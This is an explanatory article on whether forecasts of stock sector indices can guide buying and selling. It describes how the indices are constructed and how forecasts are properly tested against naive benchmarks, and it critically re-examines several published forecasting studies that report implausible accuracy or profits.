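# Can forecasts of stock sector indices tell investors when to buy or sell, and how are such claims tested?

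## What is a sector index forecast, and which decisions is it meant to guide?

A sector index is a weighted average of the share prices of companies in one part of the economy, such as banks, energy producers or drug makers. Investors can use it to follow that part separately from the whole stock market. A sector index forecast is a prediction of the index's future level, or of its gain or loss over some future period. Economists make these forecasts from interest rates and other economic data. Fund managers often use rules about the business cycle, and researchers now also use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

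Sector index forecasts are meant to help investors decide whether to enter a sector, leave it or swap it for another. Sector indices also have many uses that need no forecast. For example, a health-care fund can measure its results against the health-care index, as Pathak notes in *The S&P 500® Sector Indices*. Pathak works for S&P Dow Jones Indices, which compiles the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

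Sector forecasts are attractive because sector returns differ widely. By Pathak's count, the best sector of the S&P 500 beat the worst by an average of 45 percentage points per calendar year between 1989 and 2025. That gap is roughly what a perfect forecaster could have earned, but it would exist even if nobody could forecast anything. If the returns of eleven sectors scattered randomly around the market's return, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of 14 points, the average gap between best and worst would also be about 45 points.

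### How a sector index is built

For most American indices, the index companies S&P Dow Jones Indices and MSCI assign each company to a sector using the Global Industry Classification Standard (GICS), which they created in 1999. It has eleven sectors: Energy, Materials, Industrials, Consumer Discretionary (cars, hotels and other things households can postpone buying), Consumer Staples (food, soap), Health Care, Financials, Information Technology, Communication Services (telephone companies, media and internet platforms), Utilities and Real Estate. These are divided into 25 industry groups, 74 industries and 163 sub-industries.

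Each company gets one place at each level. MSCI's *Global Industry Classification Standard (GICS®) Methodology* (2026) assigns companies mainly by revenue, placing each in the sub-industry that matches the activity bringing in more than 60% of its sales. If no activity reaches 60%, earnings count as well. Wang (2026), in *An Overview of GICS and S&P U.S. Sector & Select Industry Indices*, explains that Amazon is in Consumer Discretionary despite its large cloud-computing business because most of its revenue still comes from retail and less than a fifth from the cloud. A forecast for Consumer Discretionary is therefore partly a forecast about cloud computing. MSCI and S&P Dow Jones Indices also redraw the boundaries from time to time, and S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) has announced the next revision for 2028.

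The next step is weighting. In most of these indices a company's weight is proportional to its float-adjusted market value, which is its share price times the number of shares that ordinary investors can actually buy. S&P Dow Jones Indices leaves out shares in the hands of governments, other listed companies and some strategic owners. The index level is then

index level = (sum of price × available shares, over all companies) ÷ divisor

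The divisor is a scaling number. Take a sector of two companies, one worth $6 billion and the other $4 billion. With a divisor of $100 million, the index stands at 100. If the larger company's shares rise 10% and the smaller one's stay flat, the total becomes $10.6 billion and the index 106. If the index company then replaces the smaller member with one worth $5 billion, the total rises to $11.6 billion, but no investor has gained anything. The index company therefore raises the divisor to about $109.4 million, which keeps the index at 106. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Index Mathematics Methodology* gives this continuity as the purpose of the divisor.

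A forecast for "the technology sector" is incomplete unless it names the index, because two indices of the same companies can have different returns. S&P Dow Jones Indices publishes two sets of sector indices that contain the same S&P 500 companies. One uses uncapped float-adjusted weights, while the other, the Select Sector series, caps the weights of the largest companies so that funds can track it without breaking US diversification rules. Wang reports that over the three years to the end of 2025, the uncapped technology index gained 38.81% a year and the capped one 33.34%. At those rates, $100 would have grown to about $267 in the uncapped index and $237 in the capped one.

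Finally, the forecaster must choose whether to count dividends. A price index follows share prices alone, while a total-return index also assumes that investors reinvest their dividends. The index milestones in the news are usually those of price indices, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' blog, but total return is the right measure for a buy or sell decision. Suppose a utilities index rises from 100 to 103 in a year while its companies pay out 3 in dividends, and Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, pay 4%. Utilities did worse than bills if only the 3% price gain is counted, but better once dividends bring the total return to about 6%.

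### How a sector ETF makes an index tradable

Investors can buy a sector ETF, an exchange-traded fund that holds the shares of a sector index and trades like a single share. They cannot buy the index itself, because it is only a number. The largest American sector ETFs follow the capped Select Sector indices.

An ETF's price usually stays close to the value of the shares it holds. The *Investor Bulletin* of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, explains why. Certain large brokers, called authorized participants, may swap a basket of the underlying shares for a block of new ETF shares, or the reverse. Suppose the holdings are worth $50 per ETF share but the ETF trades at $50.20. A broker can assemble the basket, exchange it for 50,000 ETF shares and sell those for $10,000 more than the basket cost, before expenses. The selling pushes the ETF's price back down.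 When the ETF trades below the value of its holdings, brokers buy ETF shares and redeem them for the underlying shares. ICI (2025), the trade association of American funds, also reports that ETF prices stay close to the value of the holdings.

The return on a sector index is a fair first approximation of what an investor in a fund that tracks it would have earned, before fees and trading costs. How easily an investor can trade varies by sector. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Dashboard* (2026), trading in funds and futures (contracts to trade at a set price on a later date) on the S&P 500 sectors totaled $333 billion in May 2026. Technology made up $71 billion of that and Real Estate less than $6 billion.

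### What a forecaster can predict

Forecasts of the same index can be of different kinds, which are not interchangeable. The examples below show five kinds of one-month forecast for a bank index that stands at 400 today.

| Forecast | Example | Use to an investor |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 412 | None until compared with today's level |
| Return | +3% | Comparison with Treasury bills or other sectors |
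| Direction | Up | A hint to hold or sell, with no idea of how much is at stake |
| Rank | Second of eleven sectors | Choice between sectors |
| Volatility | Standard deviation of 6% | How much to hold |

Direction is the trickiest of these, because an index can rise and still return less than Treasury bills. In 2025 the S&P 500 rose by 18% and its Real Estate sector by 3%, according to *Understanding U.S. Sector Dynamics* by Pathak, Ip and Huang. Treasury bills paid roughly 4% that year, so an investor who correctly predicted that real-estate shares would rise would still have earned more by holding bills.

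Sector rankings can change sharply from year to year. In the same authors' yearly tables, Energy ranked last of the eleven sectors from 2018 to 2020, first in 2021 and 2022, and near the bottom again in 2023. Forecasters predict volatility much more successfully than returns, because turbulent months tend to follow turbulent months. A volatility forecast doesn't show which way prices will go, but an investor can use it to limit risk by holding less of a sector when large swings are likely.

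A forecast's horizon has to match the decision it guides. An investor who reviews a portfolio once a month needs a forecast for the coming month, and even an excellent forecast for tomorrow is little help to them. Longer horizons also leave fewer past periods for testing a forecast. The S&P 500 sector indices start in 1989, so by the end of 2025 a one-month forecasting rule could be tested on at most 444 months, and a one-year rule on 37 years that included only four American recessions.

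### Selling a sector and switching between sectors

Sector index forecasts are mainly meant to guide two decisions. Market timing means moving money between an investment and cash according to a forecast. Sector rotation means staying invested in shares but moving money between sectors according to a forecast or rule.

The same sector forecast, even if correct, can give one investor a reason to sell and another a reason to buy. Suppose a forecaster expects a sector to fall 2% over the next month and the whole market to fall 5%, while cash pays nothing. A market timer with $10,000 in the sector should sell, because the holding is expected to fall to $9,800 while cash would stay at $10,000. A sector rotator with $10,000 spread across the whole market should buy the sector, because the money is expected to be worth $9,800 there and $9,500 in the market.

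The two investors are also hurt by different mistakes, because the timer needs to know how a sector will do against cash and the rotator needs to know how it will do against other sectors. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a sector will lose 2% in a month when the market loses 5%, but the sector gains 8% and the market gains 5%. Both forecasts were ten points too low. The timer stays in cash and misses the gain, while the rotator holds the sector and still beats the market by three points, because an error that affects all sectors equally doesn't change which one does best. On the other hand, a correct forecast that one sector will rise 1% doesn't help the rotator decide whether to hold it without forecasts for the other ten.

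Each decision therefore needs its own benchmark. For timing one sector, the benchmark is buying that sector and holding it throughout. Any other comparison mixes the effect of timing with the effect of choosing that sector. In the three years to the end of 2025, an investor who lost a quarter of technology's annual gain through bad timing would still have beaten the S&P 500, because technology did so well.

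A sector rotation rule can sensibly be compared with either the broad market, which an investor with no opinion about sectors can buy in a single fund, or an equal split across all sectors. Many rotation rules put equal sums into the few sectors they select, so the second comparison separates skill in selecting sectors from the effect of not weighting by market value. The two comparisons can give very different results. At the end of May 2026, according to the S&P Dow Jones Indices dashboard, Technology made up 40.6% of the large-company market, and Materials and Real Estate 1.8% each. An equal split would give every sector 9.1%. That month Technology returned 19.8% and eight of the other ten sectors lost money. The eleven sectors earned about 0.7% at equal weights and roughly 7% at market weights, so a rotation rule that made 3% would have beaten the equal split but trailed the market.

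### The measures of success

An excess return is the return above that of a safe asset such as Treasury bills, though fund managers sometimes use the phrase for the margin over a benchmark. The Sharpe ratio is the average excess return divided by its standard deviation, usually stated per year. It matters most for market timing, because a timer who sits in cash part of the time takes less risk and should expect to earn less. If buying and holding a sector earns 8% a year above bills with a standard deviation of 20%, its Sharpe ratio is 0.4. A timer who earns 6% above bills with a standard deviation of 12% has a ratio of 0.5, which means earning less overall but more per unit of risk.

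Alpha is the part of a return that exposure to the market or other standard risk factors does not explain. In the simplest version, researchers fit the equation

strategy's excess return = alpha + beta × market's excess return + noise

where beta measures how strongly the strategy moves with the market. Take the sector that falls 2% while the market falls 5%. If its beta is 0.4, a drop of 2% is exactly what the market's fall implies, and alpha is zero. The rotator did gain three points on the market that month, but by holding shares that move less than the market, and the same position would lag in a rising one. The forecast that paid off was really a forecast of the market.

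Researchers mostly estimate these numbers from a backtest, a simulation of how a trading rule would have performed on past data. The reliability of the result depends on which data they used. A researcher might try rules with look-back periods from one to 24 months on the years 1990 to 2010, and keep the best. Its record over those years is in-sample, and is bound to look good because the researcher chose the rule for doing well there. Its record from 2011 onwards is out-of-sample, measured on data not used to build or choose the rule, and is the nearest thing in a backtest to a real forecast. Even out-of-sample tests can overstate how well a rule works if the researcher adjusts it after seeing the result.

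### Why a good forecast should be hard to find

The efficient-market argument, best known from the work of the economist Eugene Fama, gives a general reason to expect modest results from these forecasts. It holds that prices already reflect what investors know, so only news moves them, and news is by definition hard to predict. Suppose a reliable public forecast put the bank index, now at 400, at 440 in a month. Nobody would sell at 400, and buyers would bid the price up today until the remaining gain was no more than the ordinary return for holding bank shares for a month. The forecast would be right but almost useless, since the rise would be over before most people could act on it. The argument does not require every investor to be clever, only that enough money is traded on any pattern people can see.

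Some predictability can survive this, for two reasons. First, the predictable returns may compensate investors for risk. In a recession investors are frightened and may need their savings, so they hold shares in banks or carmakers only if prices are low enough that they expect a high return later. An economic indicator that tracks the recession will therefore predict high returns. The pattern can persist even when everyone knows about it, because buyers are taking on a risk that others want to shed. Second, news can spread slowly. A jump in the oil price affects oil companies' shares within minutes, but its effect on a chemicals maker that buys from them is harder to work out, and investors who specialise in one industry may not be watching the other. One sector's returns could then help predict another's for a few weeks.

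A gain that comes from news spreading slowly should shrink as more investors learn to look for it. A gain that rewards investors for taking risk can last, but they have to be willing to own bank shares in the middle of a recession.

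## Does a small error in predicting an index level make a forecast useful?

A forecaster who knows nothing can predict an index level with a small error, because an index rarely moves far in a day or a month. Several studies nevertheless report errors of a few percent for sector indices, or for the shares in them, and conclude that investors can use the forecasts to decide when to buy and sell. They usually measure the error as the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average gap between the forecast and the actual level, with each gap expressed as a percentage of the actual level, whether the forecast was too high or too low.

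To judge a forecast's error, we have to compare it with the error of a naive forecast, which assumes that the index will stay at its last known value. Sitaula and Opitz (2026) made this comparison for the S&P 500 in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, using daily data from 2006 to 2025. The naive forecast missed the next day's close by 0.82% on average, and the best of their regressions and neural networks missed by 0.84%. The naive forecasts also had a correlation of 0.997 with the actual index, even though a forecast of no change never gives an investor a reason to trade.

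A forecast with a smaller error can even lead to worse trades. *High-performance stock index trading* (Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis, 2019) gives an example in which an index starts at 101 and two forecasters predict its next three values.

| Day | Actual index | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 95 | 102 |
| 3 | 98 | 92 | 101 |
| 4 | 101 | 105 | 97 |

Forecast A misses the index level by 5 points on average and forecast B by 3. But A correctly predicts every day whether the index will rise or fall from its current level, while B always gets the direction wrong. A trader who bets one unit of the index each day on the predicted direction gains 6 points in total with A and loses 6 with B.

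### Five forecasts of two Indian indices

Sen and Datta Chaudhuri (2016), in *An Alternative Framework for Time Series Decomposition and Forecasting*, studied two Bombay Stock Exchange indices. One covers consumer durables, such as refrigerators and televisions. The other covers small companies from all industries, which they treat as a sector. They averaged the daily index values from January 2010 to December 2015 into 72 monthly figures and forecast the monthly values for 2015.

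Two of the five methods used Holt-Winters smoothing, which continues the recent level, trend and seasonal pattern and gives the latest months the most weight. Two others used ARIMA, a standard statistical model that forecasts a series from its own past changes and past errors. In each pair, one version made all twelve forecasts in December 2014 and the other made them one month at a time. The fifth predicted only the trend and seasonal parts of each index, for July 2014 to June 2015.

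The table below gives their average errors. The last two rows show the errors naive forecasts would have had, calculated from the monthly index values that Sen and Datta Chaudhuri report.

| Forecast | Consumer durables | Small companies |
|---|---|---|
| Holt-Winters, whole year ahead | 7.58% | 10.62% |
| Holt-Winters, one month ahead | 4.55% | 5.36% |
| ARIMA, whole year ahead | 8.46% | 2.37% |
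| ARIMA, one month ahead | 3.59% | 3.13% |
| Trend plus seasonal part | 8.38% | 15.50% |
| Naive, one month ahead (last month's value) | 3.73% | 2.57% |
| Naive, whole year ahead (December 2014's value) | 11.46% | 2.18% |

Sen and Datta Chaudhuri call their methods robust and accurate. For consumer durables, the best method's error was 0.14 percentage points lower than that of a forecast that repeated last month's value. For small companies, their most accurate method was the year-ahead ARIMA model, which forecast an almost flat line at about 11,014 for the whole year. A naive forecast that repeated December's value of 11,072 for all twelve months was more accurate. The year-ahead methods did beat the naive forecast for consumer durables, because that index kept rising. A single year of one index is very little evidence that they would do so again.

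The best consumer durables forecasts were also poor at predicting direction. The one-month ARIMA model predicted the direction correctly in five of twelve months. The index rose in seven of the twelve, so always predicting a rise would have been right more often. The worst miss was in October, when the model forecast a fall of 2.7% and the index rose 11.2%. An investor who held the index only in months when the model predicted a rise would have gained about 3% over the year, compared with 26% from holding it throughout, assuming trades at the monthly averages.

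### Do seasonal patterns show when to buy?

Sen and Datta Chaudhuri base their trading advice mainly on seasonal strength. They split each index into a trend, a seasonal part and a random remainder, and argue that the seasonal part shows in which months a sector is strong or weak. For consumer durables, the seasonal values range from −185 points in February to +251 in October. They link the strong months to air conditioner and refrigerator sales in the Indian summer (April and May) and electronics sales in the autumn festival season.

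The seasonal value for a month is the average amount by which the index stood above or below its trend in that month. Because the trend is missing at both ends of the data, each average uses only five observations. In the five Novembers from 2010 to 2014, the consumer durables index differed from its trend by +886, −211, +504, −345 and +153 points. The average is +197, which becomes the published +182 after a small adjustment that makes the twelve seasonal values sum to zero.

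The November values vary so much that their average has a standard error of about 227 points, so they are easily consistent with a true November effect of zero. The standard errors for the other months range from about 160 to 280 points, and no month's seasonal value reaches twice its standard error. October comes closest, at 251 points with a standard error of 161. One such value among twelve months would be unremarkable even if the calendar had no effect.

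The paper's own results show this instability. When it recalculates the seasonal values after dropping 2010 and adding 2015, November falls from +226 to +42 and June from +146 to −57. The paper still concludes that the structure of the index did not change, because the sum of the trend and the seasonal value moved by less than 4% in every month compared. But the sum could hardly have moved more, because the trend was about 6,000 to 8,000 points in those months, while the seasonal values were at most a few hundred. The trend was also identical in both calculations, since it came from the same index values.

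The trend has a worse defect for anyone hoping to trade on it. It is a centred twelve-month average, which means that it looks as far forward as back. The trend value for July 2010 is

(½ × January 2010 + February 2010 + … + December 2010 + ½ × January 2011) ÷ 12

Nobody could have calculated this in July 2010, because it depends on information that was not yet available. Using such information is called look-ahead bias. Because later data are needed, an investor at the end of 2015 also has no trend value later than June, so they cannot tell whether the index is now above or below its trend.

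The fifth forecasting method has a related problem. Its forecasts are tested against only the trend and seasonal parts of the index, but investors' returns also depend on the random remainder. For June 2015, the method forecast 12,889 for consumer durables. The smoothed target was 10,793, which gives the reported error of 19%, but the index averaged 10,336, so the error against the index was 25%. Sitaula and Opitz describe the same practice in neural-network studies of the S&P 500, where measuring errors against a smoothed index can take 10 to 20 points off a typical error of about 55.

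Even a reliable seasonal pattern in the index would need careful interpretation. If the consumer durables index were always high in October and low in December, October would be a good time to sell. Also, anyone who follows Indian retailers already expects strong festival sales, so there is little reason to think share prices would respond only once the festivals arrive.

### How monthly averages create false predictability

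Monthly averages look more predictable than the prices they are calculated from. Suppose an index stands at 100 until the middle of June, jumps to 110 and stays there. Its average is 100 in May, 105 in June and 110 in July. The average rises twice although the index moved once. A forecaster who saw the average rise in June and predicted another rise in July would be right, but could not profit from the prediction, because the index had already reached 110 by the end of June.

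The economist Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that changes in monthly average prices can be partly predictable even when daily price changes are unpredictable. If a price follows a random walk, so that each day's change is independent of all earlier ones, the changes in its monthly averages have a correlation of about 0.25 from one month to the next. A model can use that correlation to explain roughly 6% of the variation in the monthly changes, but investors cannot profit from it.

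Because the monthly values are averages, last month's value is also too weak a benchmark. If an index follows a random walk, the close on the last day of June predicts July's average with an error about a quarter smaller than June's average does. On that basis, using the last close instead of last month's average would cut the benchmark error for consumer durables from 3.73% to about 2.7%, below the error of every method that Sen and Datta Chaudhuri tried.

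The same effect appears in much faster trading. *Price predictability in limit order book with deep learning model* (2024) tested a neural network on the order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell a share. As in earlier studies, the researchers measured price changes over overlapping periods. The network predicted these changes correctly 65.9% of the time, while a naive rule that repeated the last known value of the same measure was right 64.8% of the time.

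### A neural network that traded every day

Sen, Waghela and Rakshit (2024), in *Exploring Sectoral Profitability in the Indian Stock Market Using Deep Learning*, went further than Sen's earlier work by calculating trading profits. They used an LSTM, a neural network that reads a series in order and retains some information from earlier values. It used the previous 50 days of data to forecast the next day's closing price of 180 stocks, ten from each of 18 Indian sectors. A simulated investor then traded one share of each company every day. If the forecast was above that day's price, the investor bought and gained or lost the next day's price change. Otherwise the investor sold, and gained if the price fell.

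The reported profits are very large. For the carmaker Mahindra & Mahindra, they total 564,919 rupees from January 2005 to April 2024, on a share whose average price was 369 rupees. Over about 4,800 trading days, the investor would have gained an average of about 118 rupees a day, or 32% of the average share price.

No forecast could earn the reported profit. An investor who trades one share a day under these rules can earn at most the sum of the sizes of all the daily price changes, and only with perfect foresight. If the price moved by 1.5% on an average day, which is typical for a large company, that maximum would have been about 27,000 rupees. The reported profit is about twenty times as much.

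A second check doesn't depend on any assumption about daily moves. The investor either buys or sells every day, so total buying profit minus total selling profit must equal the change in the share price over the whole period, regardless of the forecasts. If the price rises by 5 rupees, the difference grows by 5 whether the investor bought (and gained 5) or sold (and lost 5). For Mahindra & Mahindra the difference is 12,155 rupees, which would mean that a share with an average price of 369 rupees ended more than 12,000 above where it started. For HDFC Bank, with an average price of 433, the difference implies a fall of more than 6,000. The profit calculation must contain an error, but the paper doesn't include enough detail to locate it.

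The accuracy figures are also hard to believe. Sen and colleagues report that the network correctly predicted the direction of the next day's price in 95.8% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the sector. If the price moved 1.5% on an average day, an investor who was right 98% of the time and reinvested the gains would multiply their money about 36 times in a year before costs. By comparison, Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis review a study of daily S&P 500 direction in which the best model was right 58.1% of the time.

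Even if the arithmetic were right, the profits would be unusable as evidence for other reasons. They cover the same years as the training data, so they are at least partly in-sample. The accuracy figures come from separate test data, but the paper does not give the dates of the training and test periods. The researchers deduct no trading costs, although the investor trades every day, and they do not compare the profits with a benchmark such as buying and holding the shares. They also chose the companies by their weight in the sector indices in 2024, at the end of the test.

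Sen and colleagues use the profits to rank sectors for investors, with shares chosen for environmental and social standards at the top and real estate at the bottom. Each company's score is its total profit divided by its average price. Companies listed for longer have had more days to add to that total, so the ranking reflects time on the market as well as profit. The food-delivery company Zomato, which listed in 2021, scores 68, while the jeweller Titan, listed for the whole period, scores 1,997. HDFC Bank's score also counts toward five of the 18 sectors.

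Earlier work had the same problems. *Analysis of Sectoral Profitability of the Indian Stock Market* (Sen, Mondal and Mehtab, 2021) applied the same trading rule to 70 shares in seven sectors. It reported a profit of 643,746 rupees on Reliance Industries, whose average share price was 439 rupees. The paper gives both 2005 and 2010 as the start of the test, so the profit averaged between a third and a half of the share price every day.

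Errors in price levels can be implausibly small too. *Precise Stock Price Prediction for Robust Portfolio Design from Selected Sectors* (Kumar, Joseph and colleagues, 2022), a student project that Sen supervised, compared several methods on Indian shares and offered the results as a guide to when to buy and sell. For six shares in metals, drugs and information technology, ARIMA forecasts of 14 days at a time missed by 3.4% to 5.6% of the average price, about what one would expect if the prices were random walks. A second method, which fits a curve made of straight-line pieces, missed by only 0.7% to 1.2%. These errors over two weeks are smaller than a share's ordinary movement in one day, which suggests that the method used prices from the days it was supposed to predict.

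### Tests that can show whether a forecast has value

The first remedy is to forecast returns instead of levels. Almost all of an index's level next month is already known today, so a level forecast gets credit for the known part. The naive forecast of a return is the historical average return, and the standard measure of improvement on it is

out-of-sample R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of the historical average's squared errors)

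If the historical average's squared errors sum to 200 and the model's sum to 198, out-of-sample R² is 1%. It is zero if the model did as well as the average and negative if it did worse. The average for each month may use only the returns before that month.

The consumer durables forecasts fail this test. When the one-month ARIMA forecasts for 2015 are converted to returns, their out-of-sample R² is −38%, meaning that their squared errors were 38% larger than those of the historical average. Without October's miss, the R² would be about +6%, which is roughly what monthly averaging alone can produce. Because one month changes the sign of the result, a twelve-month test can't settle much.

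Direction forecasts need a different test, because a high share of correct calls may only mean that the index usually rises. The economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann published one in 1992. It compares the share of correct calls with the share that would be expected if the forecasts had no connection with the outcomes:

expected share = (share of "up" forecasts × share of actual rises) + (share of "down" forecasts × share of actual falls)

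The ARIMA model predicted a rise in eight of the twelve months, and the index rose in seven. The share of correct calls expected by chance is therefore (8/12 × 7/12) + (4/12 × 5/12), or 53%. The model's share was 42%. The test divides the gap by its standard error, which gives about −0.9, while evidence of skill would need a value above roughly 1.6. Always predicting a rise would have been right 58% of the time, but the expected share would also be 58%, so the test would not count this as skill.

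The Diebold–Mariano test assesses whether one forecast is reliably more accurate than another. For each period, the researcher subtracts the naive forecast's squared error from the model's. The test statistic is the average of these differences divided by its standard error, and values beyond about ±2 are unlikely to be due to chance. If the forecasts overlap, as with monthly forecasts of the next twelve months' return, neighbouring errors reflect much of the same news, and the standard error has to allow for the resulting correlation.

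Sitaula and Opitz applied this test to their two best neural networks over 966 test days, averaging each network's forecasts across ten training runs. The statistics were +1.35 and +1.15, so both networks had larger errors than the naive forecast, but not by enough to rule out chance. Nearly four years of daily data therefore gave no sign that the networks improve on the naive forecast, though this doesn't prove that they are equally good.

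The Diebold–Mariano test is too harsh on one common kind of model, in which the forecast is the historical average plus an adjustment for some predictor, such as an interest rate. If the predictor is in fact useless, the best adjustment is zero. But the researcher has to estimate it from limited data and will get some other number, so the larger model will tend to have larger errors than the average by itself. In 2007 the economists Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a correction that adds back the squared gap between the two forecasts:

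adjusted difference = (average's error)² − (model's error)² + (model's forecast − average's forecast)²

Suppose the historical average predicts a return of 0.8%, the model predicts 1.4% and the actual return is 1.0%. The errors are 0.2 and 0.4 points, so the model did worse. Yet the adjusted difference is 0.04 − 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.24, which counts in the model's favour. The adjusted difference equals twice the historical average's error times the gap between the two forecasts. It is positive whenever the model's forecast and the actual return are on the same side of the historical average, even if the model overshoots by a lot.

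The Clark–West test therefore shows whether a predictor contains any information about returns, which an economist may want to know. An investor, however, has to act on the forecast as it was made, including its estimation error. A model can pass the test with a negative out-of-sample R², which means the historical average would have given the investor a more accurate forecast.

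## How accurate must a forecast be to justify a trade?

A forecast justifies a trade only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of trading. The accuracy required depends on how much the investor could gain or lose, what the trade costs and what the investor would otherwise have held.

### The break-even hit rate

Suppose an investor holds a fund of industrial companies, and a forecast favours health care for the next month. Whichever sector does better, it beats the other by a margin d. Selling one fund and buying the other costs c. The investor gains d from switching if the forecast is right and loses d if it is wrong. If the forecast is right with probability p, the expected gain is

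p × d − (1 − p) × d − c

which is positive when

p > 1/2 + c ÷ (2d)

With a margin of 3% and a cost of 0.2%, the forecast must be right more than 53.3% of the time. With a margin of 1%, which is more typical of a week than a month, the required accuracy rises to 60%. With a margin of 0.2%, even a perfect forecaster would only break even. Short-term forecasts must therefore be much more accurate than long-term ones, unless trading is very cheap.

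The formula assumes that each sector is equally likely to outperform the other. That is a fair starting point for choosing between two sectors, but not between shares and cash.

### Why timing against cash takes more accuracy

The best-known estimate for market timing comes from the economist William Sharpe's *Likely gains from market timing* (1975). Sharpe imagined a manager who decides each January whether to spend the year in American shares or in cash, and who pays 2% of the portfolio for each switch. According to *The Odds of Profitable Market Timing* (2021), which updates that work, the manager had to be right in 83% of years to beat an investor who held shares throughout. The manager took less risk than that investor by sometimes holding cash, so Sharpe also compared the manager with an equally volatile fixed mix of shares and cash. Beating that mix required being right in 74% of years.

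These figures are far above 53% mainly because shares usually beat cash. From 1929 to 2018 they did so in 69% of years, by an average of 16.6 percentage points. In the other 31% of years they trailed cash by an average of 15.1 points. An investor who always holds shares therefore collects all the good years without any forecasts. A timer who is right equally often in good and bad years misses some of the good ones, and breaks even before costs when

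accuracy = (0.69 × 16.6) ÷ (0.69 × 16.6 + 0.31 × 15.1) = 71%

Sharpe's required accuracy was even higher because of the 2% cost and because the key results started in 1934, after the worst of the crash that a good market timer would have avoided.

*The Odds of Profitable Market Timing* charges 1% on each purchase or sale and reports lower accuracy requirements for beating buy and hold, 71% for 1929–1972 and 61% for 1973–2018. The 61% figure is a mistake because its table compares the timer with a buy-and-hold return of 8.40% a year, which belongs to the earlier period. With the paper's own figure for the later period, 10.02%, the requirement is again about 71%. Matching an equally volatile mix took 63% accuracy in both periods.

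The same paper simulated 10,000 managers at each level of accuracy over the 90 years. About half of the managers beat the mix at 63% accuracy, and it took 72% for nearly all of them to beat it.

By the averages above, one extra percentage point of accuracy in good years is worth about 2.4 times as much as one in bad years. Chua, Woodward and To (1987), in *Potential Gains from Stock Market Timing in Canada*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating different combinations of good-year and bad-year accuracy. They found that a timer needs at least 80% accuracy in both rising and falling markets, and doubted that many managers could achieve it.

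The difficulty also depends heavily on the period. *Market Timing and Roulette Wheels* (Bauer and Dahlquist, 2001) compares buy and hold with every possible sequence of switches. From 1995 to 1999, when share prices soared, holding shares in large American companies beat about 99.8% of the more than one million sequences. Many more sequences would have beaten buy and hold in a period with a long crash.

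Fund companies often warn that missing a handful of the market's best days ruins an investor's long-term return. This is a weaker argument against timing than those above, because an investor who is out of the market also misses bad days, and there is no reason to assume that a timer would miss only the good ones. *(So) What If You Miss the Market's N Best Days?* (2025), written for the investment firm AQR, rejects the warning, as its author had in a paper more than 25 years earlier.

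### How much to hold

All these calculations assume that the investor moves everything at once. *Market Timing with Imperfect Information*, a 1989 reply to Sharpe, argued that a timer who follows optimal rules can benefit from modest information. In its example, a model with a monthly R² of 0.09 was worth 5.9% a year more than buy and hold. That R² is high for this field, where an out-of-sample monthly R² of 0.005 counts as a good result. But the paper is right that investors can get more out of a weak forecast by adjusting the size of their position than by moving everything at once.

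The usual rule for doing so is the mean-variance weight. It assumes that investors want the highest value of

expected excess return − ½ × risk aversion × variance

where variance is the square of the standard deviation and risk aversion is a number for how much the investor dislikes it. Economists often use 3. Holding a share w of the portfolio in an index multiplies the expected excess return by w and the variance by w², so the best choice is

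w = expected excess return ÷ (risk aversion × variance)

An index with an average excess return of 6.4% a year and a standard deviation of 16% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4. Its monthly excess return averages 0.53%, with a variance of 0.213%. An investor with risk aversion of 3 and no forecast would hold 0.53 ÷ (3 × 0.213), or 83% of the portfolio, in the index and the rest in Treasury bills.

If a forecast raises the expected return for next month to 0.86%, the weight becomes 134%, which means borrowing to buy more. If it lowers the expected return to 0.21%, the weight falls to about 32%. Forecasts with a monthly R² of 0.5% would be at least this far from the average in about one month in three. The rule therefore leads to large trades even on a weak signal, because the average return is small compared with monthly price swings.

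The weight also depends on risk, and drops to a quarter if the investor expects the standard deviation to double and the return to stay the same. Pinelis and Ruppert (2020), in *Machine Learning Portfolio Allocation*, applied the rule to the American market with forecasts of both return and volatility, and capped the weight at 150%. They tested it on data from 1989 to 2019 and got a Sharpe ratio 28% higher than buy and hold.

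### How an R² of 0.5% can raise returns by 38%

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, worked out how much a small R² is worth to an investor who uses this weight. They split each period's excess return into three parts:

excess return = long-run average + signal + noise

The signal is the part that the investor can forecast, and it averages zero. R² is the signal's share of the total variance.

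Each period, the investor's expected gain is the weight times the expected return. Since the weight is itself proportional to the expected return, the gain is proportional to the expected return squared. For an investor with no signal, the expected return is always the long-run average, and the average gain is

S² ÷ risk aversion

where S is the Sharpe ratio of the index. For an investor who sees the signal, the expected return varies. The average of a square is larger than the square of the average, and the difference is the variance of the signal. The average gain becomes

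(S² + R²) ÷ (risk aversion × (1 − R²))

The term 1 − R² appears because the investor now bears only the risk of the noise.

An annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4 is a monthly S² of 0.4² ÷ 12, or 1.33%. With a monthly R² of 0.5%, the second gain divided by the first is

(1.33 + 0.5) ÷ (1.33 × 0.995) = 1.38

The forecast raises the expected excess return by 38%, which for risk aversion of 3 means an increase from 5.33% to 7.37% a year. Campbell and Thompson give the example of the ratio of past company earnings to share prices, which had a monthly R² of 0.43% for the American market. By the same reasoning, using this ratio to forecast returns could raise the average return by about 36%.

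The percentage increase in return depends on the index's Sharpe ratio as well as on the forecast. The extra return is roughly R² divided by risk aversion, which here is about 2 percentage points a year for any index. An index with a Sharpe ratio of 0.3 would have a smaller return without the forecast, so the same 2 points would increase it by about two thirds.

The calculation also helps identify implausibly good results. With an R² of 9%, as in the 1989 example, the expected return would be more than eight times as high. Campbell and Thompson call regressions with a large R² "too profitable to believe" and advise investors to suspect they are spurious.

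The 38% figure holds only if the investor knows the true relationship between the signal and returns, and that relationship doesn't change. In practice the investor has to estimate it from limited data. Campbell and Thompson show in an earlier version of the paper, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, that even a genuine and stable predictor is likely to do worse than the historical average for long periods. During such a period, an investor can't easily tell whether the signal has stopped working.

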